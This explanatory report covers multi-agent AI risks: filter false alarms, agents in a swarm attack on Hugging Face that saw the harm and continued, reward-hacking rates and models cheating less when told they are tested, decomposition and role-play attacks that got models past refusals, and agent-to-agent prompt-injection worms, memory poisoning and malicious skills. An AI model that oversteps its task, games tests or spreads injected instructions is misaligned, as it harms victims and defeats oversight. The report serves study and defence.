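Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if almost everything it checks is legitimate. If 100 of 1,000,000 tasks are harmful, a filter that catches 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 99 harmful tasks and 9,999 legitimate ones.

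| | Harmful tasks | Legitimate tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 102 is real. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check them all. If the filter blocks tasks automatically, no one has to read the alerts, but 9,999 legitimate tasks fail.

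A less sensitive filter might catch 90 percent of harmful tasks and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. It would raise only about 1,000 false alarms, but it would miss 10 harmful tasks instead of 1. That would probably be an improvement if the harmful tasks were sending spam, but it might not be if they were intrusions.

Another option is to run a second filter on the alerts. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, it would leave about 98 real alerts and 100 false ones, which a person could check in a couple of days. But if it were a copy of the first filter, it would probably flag the same legitimate tasks.

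### Agents that knew and carried on

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face saw the harm, unlike the agents in the misses discussed so far. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, and often found agents writing that their own or other agents' actions were not an intended part of the task. They found no agent that had decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

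One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others asked whether taking part was ethical and went ahead. At least one recognised that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and refused to take part. Another found that it could restart or delete the company's running machines and decided not to, but kept using stolen credentials.

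The agents' scruples could be oddly selective. One agent found a way to send email from a compromised system and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset, but it first asked for consent on the message board. An agent called 38148c vetoed the plan because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that opened the way into Hugging Face was also called 38148c.

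Agents working alone also break rules they have just acknowledged. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity tests and then carried them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Agents in a group have the additional excuse that the others are doing the same.

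That excuse appears to have an effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents heard that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

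The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again when they had no earlier submissions to look at, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. These results are a reason to expect correlated errors among agents that can see one another's work, even if their tasks differ.

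Hardly any of the agents in the July attack considered telling a person. A search of all the investigators' transcripts found only three to six that did, and none of them followed through. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another saw no way to report anything. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. A clear way to contact staff might have helped, but only the few agents that looked for one.

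### When each agent leaves the problem to the others

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents behave similarly.

In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000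 each would cost $108,000, which exceeds the total budget of $100,000.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between limiting misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another task.

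The transcripts suggest why. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. Each programmer tended to stick to its own part. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies and estimated how much of each one's benefit came from more testing, discovery and repair:

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share of gain explained by testing, discovery and repair |
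|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. It seems to have made the programmers more cautious about their own parts without leading them to check the whole. The combination was the most reliable remedy in both experiments, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

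Reviews of each programmer's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either, and still left eight agents sharing that responsibility.

The explanation is less certain than the remedies. The AI model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the recommender, testing and repair consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks involved a trade-off between safety and cost rather than an attack.

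The programmers did harm while keeping to their assigned tasks, and simply telling agents to take less initiative would make that problem worse. Telling them to take more would worsen the problem seen in the Hugging Face break-in, where agents did harm by going beyond their tasks. A safety lead avoids this trade-off because its assigned task is to check the whole system.

That remedy works only if someone designed the team. The agents in the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues had no shared goal. On the shared computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

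More information did not always fix this. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. When the facts about a patient arrived in pieces, Opus 5 teams often failed to book the patient in time. In 80 percent of those failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent.

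A lead agent improved the results on the computing budget, but when agents placed group orders for food or travel, letting only a lead place the final order worked about as well as rerunning the task. These runs usually failed because an agent ordered before reading a message about what another user wanted. A technical check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent for a rerun. The remedy therefore has to match the way a particular group fails.

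### Why a test score is not a forecast

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

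| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

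The highest rate in this table is almost eighty times the lowest, so the choice of model clearly matters. But a model's rate also depends on the test, so estimates of how often it will cheat at scale vary widely. Based on this table, a company that gives 10,000 tasks a day to Claude Fable 5.2 might expect 410 cases of cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that the same model cheated about 10 percent of the time on another set of tests, which would mean about 1,000 cases. In one environment built to tempt it, the rate was 34 percent, or 3,400 cases.

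How often agents cheat depends on the tasks, and test designers choose tasks that give agents a chance to cheat. Most office work may offer fewer chances, though some offers more. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a set of programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter wording cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and a warning made four models cheat more often.

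A model may also behave better when it is told it is being tested. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark, the model's cheating rate in the tempting environment fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that tests may make newer models look more honest than they are in ordinary use.

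Tests also miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may overlook cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that its counts show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

Even an accurate rate of cheating doesn't measure how much harm each case does. The Decoder reports that AISI warns the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that are more damaging and harder to detect. A rate measured on agents working alone also doesn't account for how agents influence one another. In Vaid's networks, the chance that an agent cheated depended heavily on its neighbours.

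Reports from real use don't yet show how often agents misjudge which tasks are legitimate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, including 237 labelled as unauthorised access. An AI model sorted the complaints, nobody has verified them, and there is no count of the tasks that went well. An operator could make a better forecast by checking a random sample of its own agents' work, done with the tools, instructions and other agents they normally work with.

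## How attackers divide a harmful job into harmless-looking parts

Breaking into a company's computer systems takes a lot of tedious work. The attacker has to find out what software the company runs, look for a weakness, get in, and search the files for anything worth stealing. AI agents can now do much of this. A well-trained model will usually refuse the whole job if the attacker describes it openly, but it may do every part if the attacker asks for each one separately.

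### What an attacker gains from many agents

Many agents can search in parallel. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who used agents against 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal found one method that worked and tried it on about thirty AI companies in four days.

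Agents are also fast. Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, began one attack with a single stolen developer credential. About three hours later they had full control of the victim's cloud systems. An attack this fast can be over before the victim's staff have investigated the first alert.

Agents can also work continuously. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions so that agents could resume a campaign where they had left off. Its search for new software flaws continued while the group's members were away.

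The biggest change may be in cost. On 25 September 2026, a hacker began using agents against more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). A security researcher watched the hacker get into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Researchers estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is roughly $4 for each site attempted and less than $50 for each company breached. Reuters could not establish whether the hacker stole any data.

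A team of skilled hackers would hardly bother with a small shop, but at $4 an attempt, an attacker can afford to attack every small shop even if most attempts fail.

### Why checking each request fails

Suppose an attacker wants a company's customer records and divides the job among four agents. A real job would have more parts.

| Agent | Request | Ordinary reason for the same request | What the agent cannot see |
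|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the software a company runs | An IT department's inventory | That the person asking doesn't work there |
| B | Say which of these programs have known flaws | A routine security check | Where the list came from |
| C | Write a program that copies a database to another computer | A backup | Who owns the database and the other computer |
| D | Sort customer records by how much each customer spends | Marketing | That the records are stolen |

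A reviewer who checks the requests one at a time knows no more than the agents do. More careful review wouldn't help, because the text of each request is harmless. A reviewer who saw all four together might recognize the harmful job, but if the attacker used four accounts, or models from four companies, only the attacker would see all the requests.

The AI company could block more requests of these kinds, but it would also block more honest customers' requests. Suppose a filter can't distinguish an attacker's request from a customer's request for the same thing, so it blocks both at the same rate, *b*. If one blocked part ruins the job and the blocks are independent, a job with *k* parts succeeds with probability (1 − *b*)ᵏ. With four parts and a 1 percent block rate, the attacker succeeds 96 percent of the time. To stop half of all attacks, the filter would have to block about 16 percent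 of these requests from attackers and honest customers alike. Even then, an attacker who could restart the job once would succeed 75 percent of the time.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about an ideal defender who has the full history of requests and knows what each answer could be used for, but doesn't know which accounts are pooling their answers. To this defender, three strangers with innocent purposes can look the same as one attacker with three accounts. The defender can still do well if honest customers use long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, because a new account is then a warning sign. That advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what gets blocked. If the defender must keep false alarms low, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100 percent as the number of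 retries grows.

Practical defences did worse than the ideal one. Sun and colleagues tested ten of them on 91 harmful tasks, and allowed each to block at most 1 percent of honest requests for the same pieces of work and 0.5 percent of unrelated requests. None stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

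This result covers only what an AI company can learn from the requests it receives. The proof leaves out identity checks, which would give the company more information, and expensive new accounts, which would raise attackers' costs. The victim's own defences may also detect a break-in, even if each request looked harmless to the AI company.

### How much dividing a task helps

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the effect of dividing harmful tasks into parts on seven current models. They wrote 253 tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records, for agents working in a simulated company's systems. An agent received either the whole task at once or one part at a time, with its memory wiped after each part.

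| | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, six models | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Tasks completed, six models | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
| Tasks completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The refusal rate for divided tasks counts a refusal of any part, so the agents accepted every part most of the time. When a divided task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake. Attackers should therefore succeed more often as agents become more competent, though perhaps not steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, apparently because it overthought them.

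Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the full tasks to a small model with its safeguards removed. It refused none of them but failed to complete any. An attacker with a compliant but weak model still needs a stronger one for the difficult parts, which gives the companies that run strong models some power to prevent attacks.

The completion rates probably flatter real attackers. The researchers designed the tasks to divide cleanly, and no security staff were watching the simulated company.

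### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known real case is the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

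The group built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to groups of agents. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a system to breaking into it, or the choice of which data to take.

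In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes of review per four hours of agent work, one person could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once.

The operators role-played as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping to test a client's defences. They also divided the work so that each task looked legitimate by itself. Dividing the work makes fewer requests look suspicious, and the role-play provides an innocent explanation for those that still do. Anthropic calls the role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, which suggests that dividing the work was not enough by itself.

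Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time they had saved.

These figures come from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. If the operators did other work elsewhere, the agents' share of the whole campaign was lower than 80 to 90 percent.

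The group's hacking methods were ordinary, and it relied mostly on freely available security tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. It stood out because its program linked the techniques together and let the agents decide what to do next.

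### Which attacks of 2026 involved swarms

Most hackers in that study used AI in a more ordinary way. About 69 percent used it to develop attack tools such as malware, and only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Over the year studied, which ended in March 2026, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half to 56 percent in the second, although better detection may account for some of the rise.

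Press reports often blur the difference between a person using an AI assistant and a swarm. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), for example, reports the security company Hunt.io's finding that attackers used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to think through ways past defences, rework attack code and write phishing pages. This help was useful, but a person could still have been directing every step. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), which covers attacks on Asian organisations, uses "orchestrate" just as vaguely.

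A large number of agents doesn't make an attack the work of a swarm either. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes the use of 44 agents, but they would not be a swarm if each worked alone. To classify an attack, investigators need to know who decided on the next step and whether the agents affected one another.

| Attack | What the agents did | What people did | Best description |
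|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt.io's case, 2026 | Reworked attack code and wrote phishing pages | Apparently ran the attacks | People with AI help |
| GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, 2026 | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware | Made each targeting decision | People directing automated agents |
| Online shops, 2026 | Broke into websites | One person ran the campaign | Parallel agents, with no reported cooperation |
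| GTG-1002, 2025 | Did most of the tactical work in coordinated groups | Chose targets and approved the main steps | A supervised swarm, if the groups were large |
| GTG-10007, 2026 | Divided up reconnaissance and the work that followed a break-in | Took part in the intrusions themselves | A swarm for part of the work |

GTG-10007 is the strongest candidate for a criminal or state-linked swarm. Anthropic reports that a lead agent regularly divided work among many others running in parallel. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates. The July attack on Hugging Face was a much clearer example of a swarm, with hundreds of agents coordinating among themselves and no person directing them.

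A swarm isn't necessarily more harmful than a person with an assistant. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found in 2026. Automation lets attackers reach more victims at lower cost, but the damage to each depends on what the attackers find in the victim's systems.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 Anthropic was itself the target of a test by Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral told Anthropic that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of Cathedral's draft report. According to that account, the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers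 and internal messages, and got in through flaws in business software made by other companies. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers to find its weaknesses, but the two companies disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules.

Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every company in America. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It added that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, so the 12 hours were only part of the effort.

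According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

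Both companies have commercial interests, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and the government, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. The Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, to review the draft report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. That seems fair, because an outsider who can read salaries and internal messages has exposed a real failure, although stealing the model would have been far worse.

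Neither Yildirim nor 凤凰网 gives the number of agents, so the case tells us more about weak suppliers than about swarms.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to protect all of them. Cathedral's researchers could give up on Anthropic's own software and turn to a supplier's. Attackers can also use a flaw as soon as they find it, before defenders have had time to write a fix, test it and get it installed on every affected machine.

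That delay matters more as attackers speed up. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers targeted 88 percent of known flaws within two days. The figure presumably leaves out flaws nobody attacked, and it doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI. Still, a company that installs updates once a month would be far too slow.

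Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. An agent that fails to break into a shop has wasted a few dollars, but an agent that installs a faulty fix can take the shop offline. Detection used to make extra work for attackers, who had to rebuild their malware by hand once security products recognised it. GTG-20006 had agents that noticed when its malware was detected and kept changing it until the products no longer caught it.

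Defenders also have advantages. A software maker can search its source code before release, and one fix can protect millions of users. An attacker who splits up a task to avoid refusals leaves each agent with less information, while a defender can openly give an agent the whole problem. Mozilla's security researchers tried this when they ran Claude Mythos on the Firefox browser's code, which gave them a feeling of "vertigo", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026).

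The experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) believe that familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risks. Anthropic's cases from 2026 partly support this view. The attackers mostly relied on stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched equipment, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attacks worked because many victims had not adopted existing defences against these methods.

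Anthropic argues that the abilities that make its models dangerous also make them essential for defence. It profits from selling those models, but it can point to real examples, such as its own investigators using Claude heavily to analyse the 2025 campaign. The argument is weaker when safeguards stop defenders from using a model, as reportedly happened to Hugging Face's staff in July. Anthropic now lets verified security workers make requests that could serve either attack or defence.

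None of this evidence shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the answer probably differs from one target to another. A large software company with its own security staff may well gain as much as its attackers do. A small online shop is worse off because it runs software that other people wrote. Even if the software's maker finds a flaw before attackers do, the shop stays exposed until somebody installs the fix, and many small shops employ nobody to do that.

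## How one compromised agent can affect many others

An attacker who hijacks one agent can often reach others through it, because agents read one another's messages, search the same stored notes and install the same add-ons. The attacker may spread instructions, false information or stolen credentials this way.

### How the harm travels

A compromised agent can affect others most directly by sending them messages. Prompt injection works here too, because agents give one another information and instructions in the same plain language, as Mostafavi points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). An agent that receives the message "the client has approved the transfer, please send it" has to decide whether it is information, an instruction or a trick. Verifying who sent the message does little to help the agent decide if an attacker has hijacked the sender.

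Many teams of agents also share a memory, a store of notes that each agent searches while it works. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that one poisoned entry can mislead every agent that searches the store. Notes can also change meaning as agents summarise them for one another. In the paper's example, a note that a user authorised deleting a database at a particular time becomes a note that the user has permission to delete databases.

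A malicious agent can exploit its teammates' trust in their shared records of past successes. In the experiments in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), three agents debate each task for two rounds, and the system saves a record of each success. Before a new task, all three read the three most similar records. The malicious agent tries to get a false "correction" into a record and then use it in a later debate. The other agents may give the correction extra weight because it comes from a successful task.

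Shared files and systems can connect agents that nobody meant to connect, as OpenAI's package store did in July. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for similar gaps in publicly available programs for testing agents. One of these, mini-SWE-agent, runs each agent in its own container, a lightweight kind of sandbox. But with the default settings, one container could read data from another over a shared network. Cutting off the receiving container's network access prevented this. Another program, Harbor, gave each container a separate network and passed the same test.

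A stolen credential can spread by any of these routes. Unlike a bad instruction, which an agent may ignore, a stolen password works for anyone who has it until someone cancels it.

### A simple contagion model

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of new infections that each infected person causes. For agents, this number is

*R* = *c* × *p*

where *c* is the number of other agents an infected agent contacts and *p* is the chance that a contact passes on the infection. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak tends to grow, and if it is below 1, the outbreak fades.

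If each infected agent contacts 8 others and infects each with a probability (*p*) of 20 percent, *R* is 1.6, and each round of infections is on average 1.6 times as large as the last. The tenth round would add about 110 infections and the twentieth about 12,000. A filter that stops half of these transmissions cuts *p* to 10 percent and *R* to 0.8. The outbreak then reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

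An imperfect filter is enough if it brings *p* below 12.5 percent. Halving the number of contacts would work just as well.

These are averages, and luck matters when few agents are infected. Even with *R* at 1.6, about 30 percent of outbreaks die out by chance. An attacker can make total failure less likely by starting several outbreaks, since the probability that five separate ones all die out is about 0.2 percent.

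How long an agent stays infected also matters, because *c* counts every contact it makes in that time. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm, something that copies itself from one victim to the next without human help. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, and 84 percent against MiniMax-M2.5. The paper's projection assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, so each would infect an average of 2.0 others per cycle at the lower rate and 4.2 at the higher.

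If operators clean up 5 percent of infected agents in each cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, long enough for 100 contacts. If 40 percent of contacts transmit the infection, each infected agent would infect 40 others, as long as enough healthy agents remained. Halving the transmission rate would still leave 20 new infections, so the outbreak would continue. *AgentWorm* projects that about 95 percent of agents running on Kimi-K2.5 would be infected at any given time. Even if operators cleaned up half the infected agents in every cycle, the paper's formula gives an infected share of 37 to 58 percent, depending on the model. These projections assume a certain number of contacts, and nobody has observed such an outbreak.

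### Worms built by researchers

The idea of an agent worm dates from 2024, when Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented one they called Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet within hours in 1988. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Morris II as an email containing a prompt that an AI email assistant would both obey and copy. Each assistant that processed the email leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next.

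Agent Smith, from the same year, used an image instead of text. Gu and colleagues simulated a population of agents that could read images and met in pairs. They placed one doctored image in one agent's memory, and it spread from pair to pair. According to the paper's title, a single image can corrupt a million agents "exponentially fast". If every infected agent infects one new partner per round, the number of infected agents doubles each round and passes a million after 20 rounds. In practice, the spread slows towards the end, when infected agents mostly meet one another.

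Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that text could also copy itself between agents on the same team. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines worms that spread between agent platforms, again in a controlled setting.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that no patch can remove the weakness, because these worms exploit agents' ability to follow instructions, the same ability that makes them useful. That may be true of the model, but an operator can still stop a worm from spreading at other points in the system. For example, an email assistant that needs a person's approval before it sends anything can't forward a worm by itself.

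### Agents that finish what another agent started

An infection can spread without copying itself word for word if agents tend to continue whatever work they receive. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software. They had a model with weakened safeguards start a harmful job, then stopped it just before the harmful action. They gave the unfinished job to a second model, presented as that model's own earlier work, with the single instruction "Continue". For comparison, they also gave the second model a legitimate task and asked it directly to do the harmful one.

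| Model | Harm on a legitimate task | Harm when asked directly | Harm when continuing the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 refused or failed most direct requests but completed more than half of the jobs it inherited. A model that rarely starts a harmful job may therefore still continue one. If every agent that adopted a harmful job passed it on to three others, the number of agents adopting it would grow even at the lowest rate in the last column (3 × 40% = 1.2). Wu and colleagues did not test whether agents pass such jobs on, and they saw no outbreak.

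The content of the inherited work mattered more than the amount. DeepSeek caused no harm when it received only part of the earlier work, though it mostly stalled rather than doing the job safely. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 partial cases that included a complete, ready-to-run action, and in none of the 38 that broke off during reasoning or ordinary text. One possible precaution is for agents to pass on facts and findings but leave out prepared actions, so that the next agent has to decide for itself whether it has permission.

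Each model tried each scenario only once, and with so few trials, a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 percent. The agents also found the harmful work in their own history, which they may trust more than a message from another agent.

### Where the contagion model fails

The formula *c* × *p* treats each contact as an independent chance of infection, but copies of one model tend to share the same weaknesses. Suppose a malicious message has a 20 percent chance of fooling the model, and any message that fools one copy fools them all. With 8 contacts, *R* still averages 1.6, but only one message in five spreads, and it infects every agent it reaches. A filter that cuts the chance to 10 percent lowers the average to 0.8, which looks safe, but one message in ten still infects every agent it reaches, and an attacker can keep rewording the message until one gets through.

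The average number of contacts per agent can be just as misleading. On the July message board, a single post could reach hundreds of agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that when a few members of a network have a huge number of connections, the transmission rate needed for an outbreak falls towards zero.

The model also fails when many agents read the same source. If 5,000 agents visit a poisoned web page and it hijacks 20 percent of them, 1,000 agents are compromised even though none infected another. *R* is zero, and filtering messages between agents would not prevent the hijackings, so somebody has to fix the page. An observer can mistake this for contagion. Wu and colleagues caution that agents that behave alike may have received the same input or made the same discovery independently.

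### A skill that passed every scan

Add-on skills are the clearest example of a common source. A skill is a set of instructions that tells an agent how to do a task, such as building a web page. The agent gives these instructions about the same authority as a request from its user. Thousands of people can install the same skill from an online marketplace.

The security company AIR built a fake skill to test how well marketplaces for AI agent skills protect their users. The Hacker News' *Fake AI Agent Skill Passed Security* (2026) relays AIR's account. The skill offered to build web pages for people without technical training. AIR got it accepted into a popular collection, so it shared the collection's good reputation. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram. Every scanner that AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked it as safe.

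The scanners had examined only the package's files, which directed the agent to follow setup instructions on a web page that AIR controlled. The page was harmless at the time. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page. The new instructions made each agent send its user's email address to AIR and do nothing else. AIR counted roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. A criminal could have used the same access to read files or move data.

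Only AIR can confirm the figure of 26,000, and it is launching its own skill marketplace. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the figure, but Sequoia has invested in AIR. There is better evidence that the method works, because another security company, Trail of Bits, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

Criminals use skills too. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed by hand that 76 skills from one marketplace were malicious, including some that installed malware or stole data. The security company ESET later analysed about 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000 as malicious, or about one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. The number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of victims, because some skills are installed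 far more often than others. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of malicious skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though one user can account for several installs.

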